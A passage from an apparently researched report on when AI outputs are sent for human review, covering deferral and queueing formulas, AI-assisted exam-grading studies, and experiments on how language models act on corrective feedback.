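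Estimates from one setting may not carry over to another. Yu and colleagues' software treats unfamiliar conditions as risky, and when they moved it to ten new river stations, it flagged every case. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. When a solver starts on a new textbook, it would be reasonable to have people review every answer at first, then fewer as results come in.

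### How accurate the whole loop can be

The same quantities give the accuracy of the complete loop. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *f* the share of right answers that the check flags by mistake, and *d* the detection rate. Right answers stay right unless the check flags them and the reviewer then spoils them. Wrong answers end up right if the check catches them and the reviewer repairs them. The final accuracy *A* and the share of cases escalated *W* are

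*A* = *a*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *a*)*dh*

*W* = *af* + (1 − *a*)*d*

If the software retries automatically before escalating, *a* should be the accuracy after the retries, with the other rates measured at the same point.

Suppose the model gets 80% of answers right, the check flags 5% of those right answers, and reviewers never make a right answer wrong. If detection and repair are both 90%, *A* = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.962 and *W* = 0.04 + 0.18 = 0.22. A second case lowers detection to 56%, the bottom of the range for Georgia Tech's second textbook. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers.

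| | Detection 90%, repair 90% | Detection 56%, repair 90% | Detection 56%, perfect repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at the end | 962 | 901 | 912 |
| Wrong, never escalated | 20 | 88 | 88 |
| Wrong, escalated but not repaired | 18 | 11 | 0 |
| Escalated in total | 220 | 152 | 152 |

A perfect reviewer adds only 11 right answers to the weaker system, since accuracy cannot exceed *a* + (1 − *a*)*d*. The weaker system also sends reviewers 152 cases instead of 220, so a manager who looked only at the workload would think the model had improved.

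False alarms matter less when they are rare and reviewers are careful. If the check flagged 30% of right answers and reviewers changed a tenth of those to wrong ones, accuracy in the first column would fall from 96.2% to 93.8%, and the workload would almost double to 42%.

*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) uses equivalent formulas for a system in which a cheap screening step decides which work a language model should review. Screening saves money if it costs less than the reviews it avoids. If 22% of cases are escalated, for example, each check must cost less than 78% of the cost of a review. According to the paper, the share of wrong answers must be measured in real use, because testers choose how many errors to plant in their tests.

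The formulas treat each rate as fixed, but changing one may change another. For example, a more sensitive check might catch errors that are harder to repair. If detection rose from 56% to 90% and reviewers repaired only half of the newly caught errors, the loop would reach 93.5%, instead of the 96.2% expected if the repair rate stayed the same.

### Errors that the check shares with the answer

Detection can be high for some errors and zero for others. Suppose the simulator catches 95% of the mistakes made after the diagram is read, but none of the misreadings that also go into its own input. If these shared misreadings cause 5% of wrong answers, the simulator catches 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of all wrong answers. If they cause 41%, it catches 0.95 × 0.59, or about 56%. The simulator is equally good in both cases, and refining it would do little in the second because most of the errors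 it misses are shared misreadings.

Agreement between repeated runs has the same weakness. Saketos and colleagues had small Qwen models answer each question 20 times. When all 20 runs agreed on an answer in MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, it was right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another. A deferral rule that used the agreement score without adjusting it incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on these questions as the best rule that learned from reviews.

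A second reading of the diagram helps less the more often it repeats the first reader's mistake. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) illustrates dependent errors with a source that is wrong 10% of the time when a reference is right, but 60% of the time when the reference is wrong. If a second reader had those error rates, and always made the same mistake as the first when both were wrong, software that flags every disagreement would catch 40% of the shared misreadings. In the 56% example, detection would rise to 72% and final accuracy from 90.1% to 93.0%.

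If the second reader were wrong 10% of the time regardless of the first, it would catch 90% of those misreadings. Detection would then reach 93% and final accuracy 96.7%. Either second reader also causes false alarms through its own mistakes, so the workload rises from 15% of cases to 26% with the dependent reader and 30% with the independent one. The extra work seems justified for the independent reader. A designer choosing between two candidates should compare how each performs on diagrams that the first reader got wrong, since their overall error rates may be similar.

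### Another retry or a person

When an answer fails the check, another retry costs less than a review but may release a wrong answer.

Let *E* be the expected cost of escalating now, which is *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*. A retry costs *k*. With probability *r* it gives a right answer that passes, with probability *m* it gives a wrong answer that passes, and otherwise the case goes to the reviewer as before. Comparing the two options shows that a retry is worthwhile when

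*rE* > *k* + *m*(*L* − *E*)

The left side is the saving from answers the retry corrects. The right side is the cost of the retry plus the added harm from wrong answers that would otherwise have reached a person. With a 3-minute review, a 30-minute error and a reviewer who gets 90% of these cases right, *E* is 6 minutes. If a retry costs the equivalent of 0.1 minutes and succeeds 40% of the time, it is worth making when fewer than about 10% of retries release a wrong answer. Cases that fail again are likely to be harder, and if the next retry would succeed only 10% of the time, the limit falls to about 2%.

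This calculation looks one retry ahead. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats a longer sequence of such choices as an optimal-stopping problem, the branch of mathematics concerned with when to stop gathering evidence and act. In Shaikh's version, a small model can hand its work to a larger one partway through an answer, but the larger model could equally be a person. If the only alternative is to finish the answer without help, the small model should hand over when its chance of success falls below

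*q* − *c*/*L* + (cost of the remaining steps)/*L*

At the last step no costs remain, so the policy reduces to the basic rule. Earlier, it can be worth continuing even below that rule's threshold, because the next step may show whether the answer is going well. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which has value even if nobody expects the share price to rise on average. The best policy still uses a threshold, but the threshold changes from step to step.

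Shaikh's proof assumes that, given whether the final answer would be right, each new piece of evidence is independent of the others. Retries that start from the same description break this assumption. In the battery example, a fifth answer of −3 adds no information to the first. The software should either read the diagram again or call the reviewer. Shaikh's test with two coding models confirmed two of three predictions, including that handing over midway beat waiting for a finished answer at equal cost. But the test used a constant threshold, so it didn't evaluate the changing one.

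### Ranking cases when reviewers are short of time

The rule so far assumes that a reviewer is available for any case worth reviewing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that review capacity does not grow just because AI agents produce more work. It cites a report that Stripe's coding agents produce more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, which must pass human review. The figure does not show how thoroughly people read them.

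When time is short, a reviewer should start with the cases that have the largest expected gain per minute of review. The table lists four invented cases in which every error is equally harmful and reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one.

| Case | Chance it is wrong | Repair rate | Minutes | Errors repaired per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible reversed battery | 50% | 95% | 2 | 0.24 |
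| Unclear wire crossing | 40% | 90% | 2 | 0.18 |
| Probable false alarm | 20% | 90% | 3 | 0.06 |
| Three equations with complex numbers | 90% | 30% | 10 | 0.03 |

A reviewer who has ten minutes and starts with the riskiest case would spend all ten on the equations and repair 0.27 errors on average. Reviewing the other three cases instead would take seven minutes in total and repair about one error.

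*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on the chance of an error, the impact, whether the reviewer can act and how long the review takes. The measured benefit of this fuller ranking was modest. When reviewers had time for 20% of cases, ranking by risk alone did nearly as well on one measure of wrong answers left in circulation. The fuller ranking did better on another measure, but that result relied on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer could act on. Ranking by risk alone may be good enough where repair rates and review times are similar across cases.

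With several reviewers, sending one case to the best reviewer can leave a worse reviewer for the next. Suppose an engineer gets 95% of both DC and AC circuits right, while a teaching assistant gets 90% of DC circuits right but only 60% of AC circuits. Each has time for one case. If a DC circuit arrives first and goes to the engineer, the AC circuit is left for the assistant, and the expected number of right answers is 1.55. Giving the DC circuit to the assistant and the AC circuit to the engineer raises it to 1.85.

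Alves and colleagues solve this problem for whole batches of cases. They train one model to predict how likely each expert is to be right on each case, then use an optimisation program to find the best assignment within each expert's workload limit. Training requires only one expert's decision per case, which is all that most organisations have. In tests on bank-account fraud, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. However, the nine fraud analysts were simulated by programs written to err in a regular way, and real people's mistakes may be harder to predict.

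### When cases have to wait

Cases arrive at an uneven rate, and a backlog delays every case behind it. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Platforms commonly send a post for review if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Fixed thresholds cause long delays on busy days and leave reviewers idle on quiet days, when they could be preventing more of the software's mistakes.

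Lykouris and Weng instead admit a post to the queue only if the harm a review is expected to prevent exceeds the delay it will cause to other posts. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. They also show that the most borderline posts aren't always the best ones to review, because posts of a type that looks harmless on average may vary widely in harm. In a circuit course, the equivalent might be a type of diagram that the model usually reads correctly but occasionally gets badly wrong.

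Saketos and colleagues apply a similar idea to answers from language models. In their experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case, and the experts have a 35% chance of finishing a case in any round. Without the waiting penalty, the software should send an answer to an expert if its chance of being right is below 75%. With the penalty, their formula gives a threshold of at most 69%, even when the queue is empty. The threshold falls as the queue grows, and once eight cases are waiting, the software can't send any more. A student who submits homework when the queue is long may therefore get an unreviewed answer that a person would have checked at a quieter time.

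Both queueing studies assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers' accuracy falls with workload, each added case delays the cases after it and makes mistakes on them more likely. In the earlier example, raising detection from 56% to 90% increased overall accuracy from 90.1% to 96.2%. If the heavier workload also cut the repair rate from 90% to 60%, overall accuracy would reach only 90.8%, eliminating nearly all the benefit of the better check.

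*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) lets the deferral rule depend on how many cases a person has already handled. One simulated reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100%, and then tires towards 70%. The software learns to save difficult cases for when sending them to the person will help most, and it outperformed rules that assumed constant accuracy. The simulated reviewers don't recover within a session, so the simulation can't show whether a short break would work as well as a more sophisticated rule.

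### Cases that the reviewer cannot resolve

If a case is still in doubt after a review and the reviewer can't supply the right answer, the options are to release the model's answer, mark it as unverified, withhold it, or ask a second expert.

The same comparison of expected time applies. Suppose a wrong solution wastes 30 minutes, as before. A warning label halves that, but if the solution is right, a student wastes 2 minutes checking it. A second expert spends 5 minutes and settles 70% of cases correctly, and the system withholds the rest. For each solution withheld, an instructor has to spend 10 minutes writing one by hand. The table gives the expected time spent, in minutes.

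| Chance the answer is right | Release | Mark as unverified | Second expert | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |
| 70% | 9 | 5.9 | 8 | 10 |
| 20% | 24 | 12.4 | 8 | 10 |

On these figures, the system should add a label to answers that are probably right and send answers that are probably wrong to a second expert, or withhold them if no other expert is available. The label is worth adding only if readers act on it, because a wrong answer would otherwise still waste the full 30 minutes.

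A second expert is most useful when they are not much more likely to fail on the cases the first expert got wrong. Two engineers who see the same faulty description of a circuit may both accept it. Montreuil and colleagues' method chooses both which expert to ask and what information to give them, and it adds information only if this is expected to reduce errors by enough to justify the cost. Sending the original diagram to a teaching assistant might therefore help more than sending the description to a professor.

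The theory of choosing among several experts can also rest on assumptions that fail in hard cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn which expert to ask while collecting under 40% of the expert answers that standard training needs. One of its guarantees assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. But a question with a missing component value has no right answer, and passing it from one expert to another only takes up more of their time. The software needs a limit on referrals and a safe default when it reaches that limit. If it releases the model's last answer, a case that several people doubted will look to the student like one that passed.

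## Exam-grading studies: how well different warning signs pick the cases

University exams are convenient for testing rules for choosing cases, because people have already scored every answer. Researchers can have a model grade the same papers, apply a rule that accepts some of its scores, and compare the accepted scores with the teaching assistants' scores.

A grading model has no equivalent of the circuit simulator, so the software has to rely on indirect warning signs, such as the model giving different scores when it grades the same answer twice.

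Most of these studies measure agreement with R². They plot each student's AI total against the assistants' total and fit a straight line to the points. R² is the share of the variation in the AI totals that the line explains. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the two sets of totals have no linear relationship. R² would also be 1 if the AI gave every student exactly half the assistants' score, so it can be high even when the scores are wrong.

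### Spread across repeated runs

One warning sign is disagreement between repeated runs. Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024) tested this on the exams of 252 ETH Zurich students in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*. The software scored each question part ten times, then calculated the average of the scores and their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. A score of 14 ± 2 was more trustworthy than 14 ± 5, though the researchers warned that either could be wrong.

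The software accepted a whole exam, worth 65 points, if its standard deviations added up to less than 10 points and its AI total was above 1 point. This kept 212 of the 252 exams (84%), but R² rose only from 0.46 to 0.49, so the AI scored the accepted exams almost as badly as the full set.

The filter failed partly because only the scoring was repeated. Mathpix, a handwriting reader, first turned the pages into text, and GPT-4V described the drawings in words. GPT-4-32k then scored that text ten times. If the transcription was wrong, all ten runs started from the same mistake and could agree closely on a wrong score.

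One question asked for a graph of temperature (*T*) against entropy (*S*) in an aircraft engine. GPT-4V's description of one student's graph gave the vertical axis as "I", possibly for intensity, and suggested that *S* might stand for distance. Scoring that description ten times could not correct the mistake, because every score would be based on the same faulty description, as with the reversed battery.

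Repeating the transcription as well would help only if the misreadings varied from one reading to the next. Kortemeyer and colleagues also had GPT-4V read one messy page five times. The five transcriptions differed in many symbols, but all of them gave a temperature of 0.003 °C as 0.2036 or 0.203.

Newer models score more consistently, which makes variation between runs a less informative warning sign. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (Cvengros and Kortemeyer, 2025) reports the results of running OpenAI's o4-mini five times on an exam taken by 296 ETH students. A student's total typically differed by about 2 points out of 60 between two runs. Yet the model gave fewer points than the teaching assistants on 24% of the 13,616 question parts and more points on 14%.

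In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a narrower version of the test in a calculus course at the University of California, Irvine. They had o3-mini grade the hardest quiz answers three times and flagged an answer if exactly one run gave full credit. This rule does not flag an answer when all three runs misjudge the same faulty transcription, or when two runs give full credit and the third does not.

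Independent reviewers examined 3,851 of the Irvine system's graded answers and found problematic transcriptions in 12% and incorrect evaluations in 11%. The researchers acknowledge that they don't yet have a systematic rule for deciding when to call in a person.

### Distance from the expected score

Another approach asks whether a score is surprising for that student on that question. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that test designers developed to study exam questions. The version in the ETH studies estimates the chance *p* that a student earns credit on an item as

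*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

In this formula, *θ* is the student's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The software estimates all three from the AI's scores, because in a real exam it would have no human scores yet. If *s* is the AI's score as a fraction of the available points, the risk of accepting it is

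Risk = |*s* − *p*|

The software accepts the score if the risk is below a chosen limit and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. For example, on an invented item with *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, a strong student with *θ* = 2 has a 95% chance of earning credit, so a score of zero has a risk of 0.95 and goes to a reviewer. A weak student with *θ* = −1 has an 18% chance, so full credit would have a risk of 0.82 and also go to a reviewer, while a zero would have a risk of 0.18 and probably be accepted.

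Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, tested this on 342 first-year exams graded by GPT-5. On one exam, an otherwise strong student made a sign error and then worked correctly from the wrong value. The teaching assistant gave credit for the later steps, but the model gave none for the step after the error and awarded 1 point instead of 2. The software flagged four decisions in a row because the low scores were so unexpected for this student, and a reviewer would have seen the problem.

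Without any filter, R² was 0.85. A risk limit of 0.3 accepted about 81% of the decisions and raised R² to 0.89. A limit of 0.2, combined with a rule that the model must have given at least a tenth of the credit, raised R² to 0.95 but left about 70% of the decisions to people. Kortemeyer and colleagues consider the model ready for real use on only the remaining 30% or so.

Much of that 70% probably comes from the added rule requiring some credit. The model gave partial credit in only 8% of decisions and awarded less than half of the available points on average, so the rule would send more than half of the decisions to people before the software assessed the risk.

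The item-response filter's formula gives weak students less protection from wrongly low scores. If the model wrongly gives a weak student a zero, the software does not treat the score as unusual, but it would escalate the same mistake on a strong student's paper.

The filter is also worse at catching mistakes that the model makes on nearly every paper than at catching isolated ones. If the model can't read a certain kind of graph and gives almost every student a zero, the software will estimate that the question is very hard. A zero then becomes the expected score and is rated as low risk.

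Some grading errors in the calculus exam occurred because the software gave the model only the pages assigned to each problem. Some students wrote on other pages or attached extra sheets, so the model could mark their work as missing. A clearer answer booklet would prevent many of these errors without using any reviewer time.

### Accepting only scores that give credit

Under the minimum-credit rule, the software accepts a model's score only if it is at least a fraction *t* of the available points. A person grades any work that scores lower. The rule is based on earlier experience that models mark correct work as wrong more often than the reverse.

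Cvengros and Kortemeyer report how this worked on the chemistry exam. The last column below adds the two kinds of disagreement.

| Minimum credit | Parts accepted | Accepted score too low | Accepted score too high | Accepted score differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24% | 14% | 38% |
| 10% | 59% | 21% | 24% | 45% |
| 50% | 47% | 11% | 25% | 36% |
| 100% | 27% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Under the strictest rule, no accepted score is too low, because full credit can't be less than the student deserves. But one in five accepted scores was too high, or roughly 735 question parts. For example, one student got full points for an equation in which the electric charges didn't balance. Appeals are unlikely to correct these mistakes, because few students complain about points they haven't earned.

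At 10%, the filter made the accepted scores less accurate by this count. It removed 41% of the parts, nearly all of them zeros, and about seven in ten of the removed scores had matched the assistants'. Reviewers would have checked scores that were right more often than the accepted ones.

Yet R² rose from 0.91 to about 0.95 under the same 10% rule, probably for a reason Kortemeyer gives in *What a difference two years make* (2026). After filtering, the number of accepted parts varies by student, and a student with more of them can earn more points from both graders. The two totals therefore rise and fall together even if the graders disagree on many individual scores.

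The item-response filter had a similar effect on the chemistry exam. With a risk limit of 0.5, it accepted 85% of the parts and improved the R² for the totals, but exact agreement on individual parts stayed at 64%. An instructor who saw only the R² could easily think the filter had removed many more errors than it had.

A simpler rule may work as well in some exams. The model was worse than chance at scoring the question that asked students to draw on a graph, so people could grade all questions of that kind. The instructor can decide this before the exam, without a statistical model.

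### One exam, three scoring systems

The thermodynamics exam offers a rare comparison over time, because ETH researchers returned to the same 252 papers with newer systems.

In *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics*, Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2024) used GPT-4o to transcribe the exam papers and GPT-4-Turbo to score them. They combined the item-response filter with a rule that only people could mark an item wrong. In November 2026, Kortemeyer gave GPT-6 Astra each student's complete exam as a PDF, with the worked solutions and the scoring rules. This model processed the handwriting and drawings without transcription.

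The table gives R² for exam totals. "Accepted" counts scoring decisions, except that the earliest system accepted or rejected whole exams.

| System | Warning sign | Accepted | R², all work | R², accepted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-32k | Spread over ten runs | 84.1% | 0.459 | 0.491 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Item-response risk, credited items only | 50% | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.908 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, stricter | Same | 21% | 0.43 to 0.48 | 0.959 |
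| GPT-6 Astra | The model's own review flags | 62.8% | 0.937 | 0.980 |

GPT-6 Astra graded the full set of work better than GPT-4-Turbo graded the half where its grades looked most reliable. In this case, using a better grading system helped more than filtering the results of a weak one.

The change was greatest on the engine graph, where R² went from 0.003 in the earliest study to 0.081 and then 0.803. On a numerical question, R² rose from 0.143 to 0.743. These comparisons use all the students' answers, so they don't depend on any filter. Kortemeyer can't say how much of the gain comes from the model, because the scoring rules and the rest of the process also changed. But dropping the written description of each graph removed the step that had made the first filter fail.

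The results for GPT-4-Turbo also leave out a group of likely errors. If the AI gave no points for any item in a question part, the software treated that part as skipped and excluded it from the comparison. The assistants had given some credit on 43% of those parts. If a real grading system had treated them as blank, many students would have lost points without a reviewer checking their work.

GPT-6 Astra's totals still weren't interchangeable with the assistants', because they averaged nearly 2 points higher at every level of performance. R² doesn't measure such a shift, but the extra points could matter to a student just below the pass mark of 26.

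### Review flags from the model itself

GPT-6 Astra recommended human review when, for example, handwriting was illegible, final answers conflicted, or the scoring rules were ambiguous. If it flagged any item, the software set aside the whole question part. This left 37.2% of the decisions to people overall, and 54.3% on the engine problem. On that problem, R² was 0.86 for all the work and 0.97 for the parts that were not set aside.

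A flag can identify a specific difficulty on the page, which neither repeated runs nor an item-response model can do. However, the flags depended on the AI model's own judgment, and Kortemeyer could not inspect the exact criteria. An instructor also can't adjust these flags like a risk limit, for instance to fit the number of hours that reviewers have.

Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how many errors such flags miss. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, they used GPT-5.5 to grade 520 submissions from two stages of India's physics olympiad selection and one university exam. The model labelled its confidence in each score and could also request a review. In the national exam, its scores differed from the official ones by an average of 6.0% of the available marks when its confidence was high, and 17.0% otherwise.

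In the final selection camp, the model graded 1,724 of 1,898 question parts with high confidence and did not flag them for review. On 87 of those, its score differed from the official score by more than one point.

The published percentages imply that about 147 of the 1,898 parts had a difference that large. The confidence labels and flags sent 174 parts to a person and therefore caught about 60 of the 147, or roughly 40%. About a third of the 174 had a large difference, compared with 5% of the rest. The flagged parts are a good place for a reviewer to start, but most of the large differences remain in the accepted scores.

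How much those disagreements matter depends on what the scores are used for. Using totals from five separate papers, the AI chose the same five students for the national team as the human examiners, but ranked them in a different order. In the single national exam, it agreed with the examiners on only seven of the top ten.

### A list of known misreadings

The Georgia Tech group that built the circuit solver also studied how models read students' homework. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,334 handwritten solutions from 29 students in a circuits course. Experts corrected the transcriptions of 513 of these, so the researchers could count each model's misreadings and check whether each one changed the grade.

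The last column below is the number of misreadings multiplied by the share that changed the grade. GPT-5.1 did all the grading, whichever model read the handwriting.

| Model reading the handwriting | Solutions with a misreading | Misreadings per solution | Misreadings that changed the grade | Grade-changing misreadings per 100 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.6% | 0.61 | 7.6% | 5 |
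| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 1.23 | 14.7% | 18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 2.05 | 17.9% | 37 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 2.76 | 18.1% | 50 |

Misreadings were common, but most didn't affect the grade because they involved details the scoring rules didn't check. Misread symbols, such as a lost minus sign, changed the grade more often than misread diagrams. A reviewer who corrected every misreading would mostly be fixing details that don't affect the grade. Those details might matter a great deal in another task, such as simulating the student's circuit.

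Even if each misreading is unlikely to change a grade, the grade-changing ones can add up. GPT-5.1 made more than one grade-changing misreading for every three solutions it read, though some solutions may have had several.

When Gemini 3 Pro Preview transcribed the solutions, misreading was no longer the main obstacle to matching the experts' grades. GPT-5.1 matched the experts' exact deductions on 74.3% of solutions when it graded from Gemini's transcriptions, and on 74.5% when it graded from corrected transcriptions. Even a perfect check for misreadings would have left about a quarter of the grades different from the experts'.

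Sun and colleagues then tested a warning sign based on past mistakes, using the other 821 solutions.

1. The researchers summarised the misreadings they had found in the first 513 solutions.
2. GPT-5.1 graded the new solutions from transcriptions by another model or by itself.
3. For solutions that had lost points, GPT-5.1 searched the transcription for similar misreadings and labelled each suspected one as high or low confidence.
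4. A teaching assistant regraded any solution with a low-confidence suspicion, because it can be hard to tell a misreading from the student's own mistake. GPT-5.1 regraded the other suspicious solutions, with the list of suspected misreadings to help it.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro reading | GPT-5.1 reading |
|---|---|---|
| Regraded by the assistant | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Regraded by the model | 20.6% | 25.1% |
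| Exact deductions right, before | 69.9% | 66.9% |
| Exact deductions right, after | 74.4% | 75.8% |

These gains are useful and took very little human work, but the assistant can't have produced all of them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the solutions, the number with the right deductions rose by 37, but the assistant saw only about 27 solutions. With GPT-5.1, the number rose by 73, and the assistant saw about 36. The model's own regrading must therefore account for at least half of the improvement with GPT-5.1. Some of that might have come just from making a second attempt. Having the model regrade without the list of misreadings would test this.

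In the version with Gemini 2.5 Pro, around 210 of the 821 grades still differed from the experts' grades. Even if the assistant had got every regrade wrong, most of the remaining errors would have been in solutions that no person had seen.

The process also did not include a check for undeserved credit, because only solutions that had lost points could be regraded. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because misreadings mostly cause wrongful deductions, and because solutions with deductions are a minority. But a model can also correct a student's mistake while transcribing it. Yu and colleagues at Irvine told GPT-4.1-mini not to do this, but it still did in under 2% of their samples. A student whose mistake was corrected this way could get full points, and the Georgia Tech process would not regrade the solution.

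### Hours, human scores and flagged work

Coverage counts decisions, so the 62.8% that GPT-6 Astra didn't flag may not be 62.8% of the grading time. Checking one feature of a diagram may take longer than checking several numbers, and a reviewer often has to read the surrounding work to judge a single item.

For the chemistry exam, the cost of scanning would cancel the saving from grading with the model. Cvengros and Kortemeyer estimate that assistants' grading costs about $2,250 for 296 students. If people graded half of the work and the model graded the rest, the cost would be about $1,225, including $100 for the model. But senior staff spent time worth about $1,400 on scanning, which would bring the total above the cost of ordinary grading. A department that already scans its exams would avoid this cost.

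The human scores used for comparison also contain mistakes. In one chemistry answer, the student wrote Ti (titanium) where the correct answer was Tl (thallium). The model gave no credit, but the assistant who graded the answer gave full credit, probably after misreading the letter, so the comparison counts the model's score as an error. In the Georgia Tech study, a graduate assistant matched the experts' exact deductions on only 81% of solutions.

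People disagree most about answers that are partly right. Pathak and colleagues cite a study by Tang, Ambrose and Cheng in which four instructors scored physics answers. When the instructors judged each answer as a whole, their agreement on answers of middling quality was 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they used a checklist, it was 0.89. More explicit rules also helped the olympiad group's model. Rewriting the rules for one quantum mechanics question as separate items raised the model's exact agreement with the official scores from 15% to 45%. Clearer rules may prevent more disagreements than a better filter would catch, and instructors need to write them only once.

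None of the R² figures for accepted work includes a person's corrections. Kortemeyer got 0.980 for GPT-6 Astra by removing the flagged question parts from both the model's totals and the assistants'. In a real exam, a reviewer would score those parts, and they would count towards the final grade. If the reviewer overlooked a mistake or accepted a wrong score from the model, the final totals could be less accurate than the totals for accepted work alone.

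The Georgia Tech test included human regrades in the final result, but its accuracy figures combine them with the model's regrades. A fuller test would give reviewers the flagged papers, show the model's scores on half of them, and have independent experts check the final grades. It would also include a random sample of unflagged papers.

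## Experiments on models: what happens after a correction is given

A reviewer's comment is useful only if the model acts on it. The Georgia Tech results can't separate the effect of a comment from that of a plain retry. Experiments can do this by comparing several kinds of feedback, and no feedback, on the same wrong answers.

### Ten rounds of near-perfect feedback

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much good feedback can improve a model's answers. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the correct answer and sometimes a full worked solution, commented on the attempt without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again with the whole history in its prompt, for up to ten rounds.

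The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks included competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia, broad multiple-choice exams and long multiplication.

Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared the final scores with the accuracy a solver would reach if it acted on all the sound feedback. Even the best solvers finished 15% to 25% short of that level on AIME and 3% to 8% short on GPQA. Llama 4 Maverick ended at 73.3% on AIME and 96.5% on GPQA. In a multiplication task with base-16 rules, no solver got above 20%.

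The GPQA score looks better than it is because each question has four options, and a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by the fourth attempt. In the multiple-choice tasks, the solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options.

The explanations did help. Maverick scored 26.7 points higher on AIME 2024 with them than when the feedback was only "The answer is wrong!", though the test has just 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems.

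A second model, o4-mini, then classified the problems that Claude never solved by cause of failure. Depending on the task, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning the solver failed to incorporate clear and accurate feedback. Most of the others involved poor feedback. The label covers both a solver that ignores good advice and one that follows it but can't do the calculation, as seems to have happened with the three simultaneous equations at Georgia Tech. A reviewer would need to know which it was, because explaining the mistake again won't help a model that can't do the arithmetic.

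Jiang and colleagues looked for a cause of these failures but found none. The solver's confidence in its first answer didn't predict failure, nor did the subject's popularity on Wikipedia or the number of reasoning steps. Different solvers failed on different questions, so it may help to try another model before asking the reviewer for a second comment.

Making the solver's output more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, but still fell short of the target. Every discarded answer in the experiment was wrong, but a real loop with false alarms would sometimes discard the right one.

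### How many repairs would have happened anyway

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) includes the comparison that the circuit study lacked. A model revised each of 1,000 replies that users had objected to in real conversations twice, once with the user's feedback and once with only an instruction to improve the reply.

| Model | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
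|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (large) | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (small) | 26% | 53% |

The users contributed 19 percentage points of the 89%, because the large model could resolve most of the cases just by trying again, as the first column shows.

The small model gained more points from feedback, but it also had more failures to fix, and feedback fixed a smaller share of them. The large model failed about 300 cases without feedback and succeeded in 215 of those with it, or roughly 72%. The small model failed about 740 and succeeded in 274 of those with feedback, or 37%.

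Unaided attempts would probably succeed less often on escalated cases, which have already survived automatic retries.

The figures for real conversations are rough. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision addressed the user's feedback, and its agreement with human annotators was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This method would also count a revision as successful if the model followed mistaken feedback.

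A second test is more reliable, with agreement of 0.81. The researchers planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by reversing a condition in a computer program. They then varied how much the feedback revealed.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

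The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, so small differences between rows may not mean much. Telling the large model what was wrong gave about two-thirds of the benefit of telling it how to fix the error, but for the small model it gave only about half. A reviewer working with a strong model may therefore be able to write shorter comments. However, errors planted in a good answer are probably easier to fix than a model's own, so these success rates are likely too high for escalated cases.

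Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that an AI judge can't reliably tell whether a correction worked. For the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had resolved the problem, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. It chose the successful revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small model. Software that used such a judge to choose the final answer would often discard the successful revision.

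More detailed feedback doesn't always help. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on planning puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking did best with feedback that included suggestions, solving 68% of the puzzles, but with another prompting style it solved fewer as the feedback became more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini did no better with feedback than when the software saved their progress and simply prompted them again.

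### Pointing to the wrong step, or giving the answer

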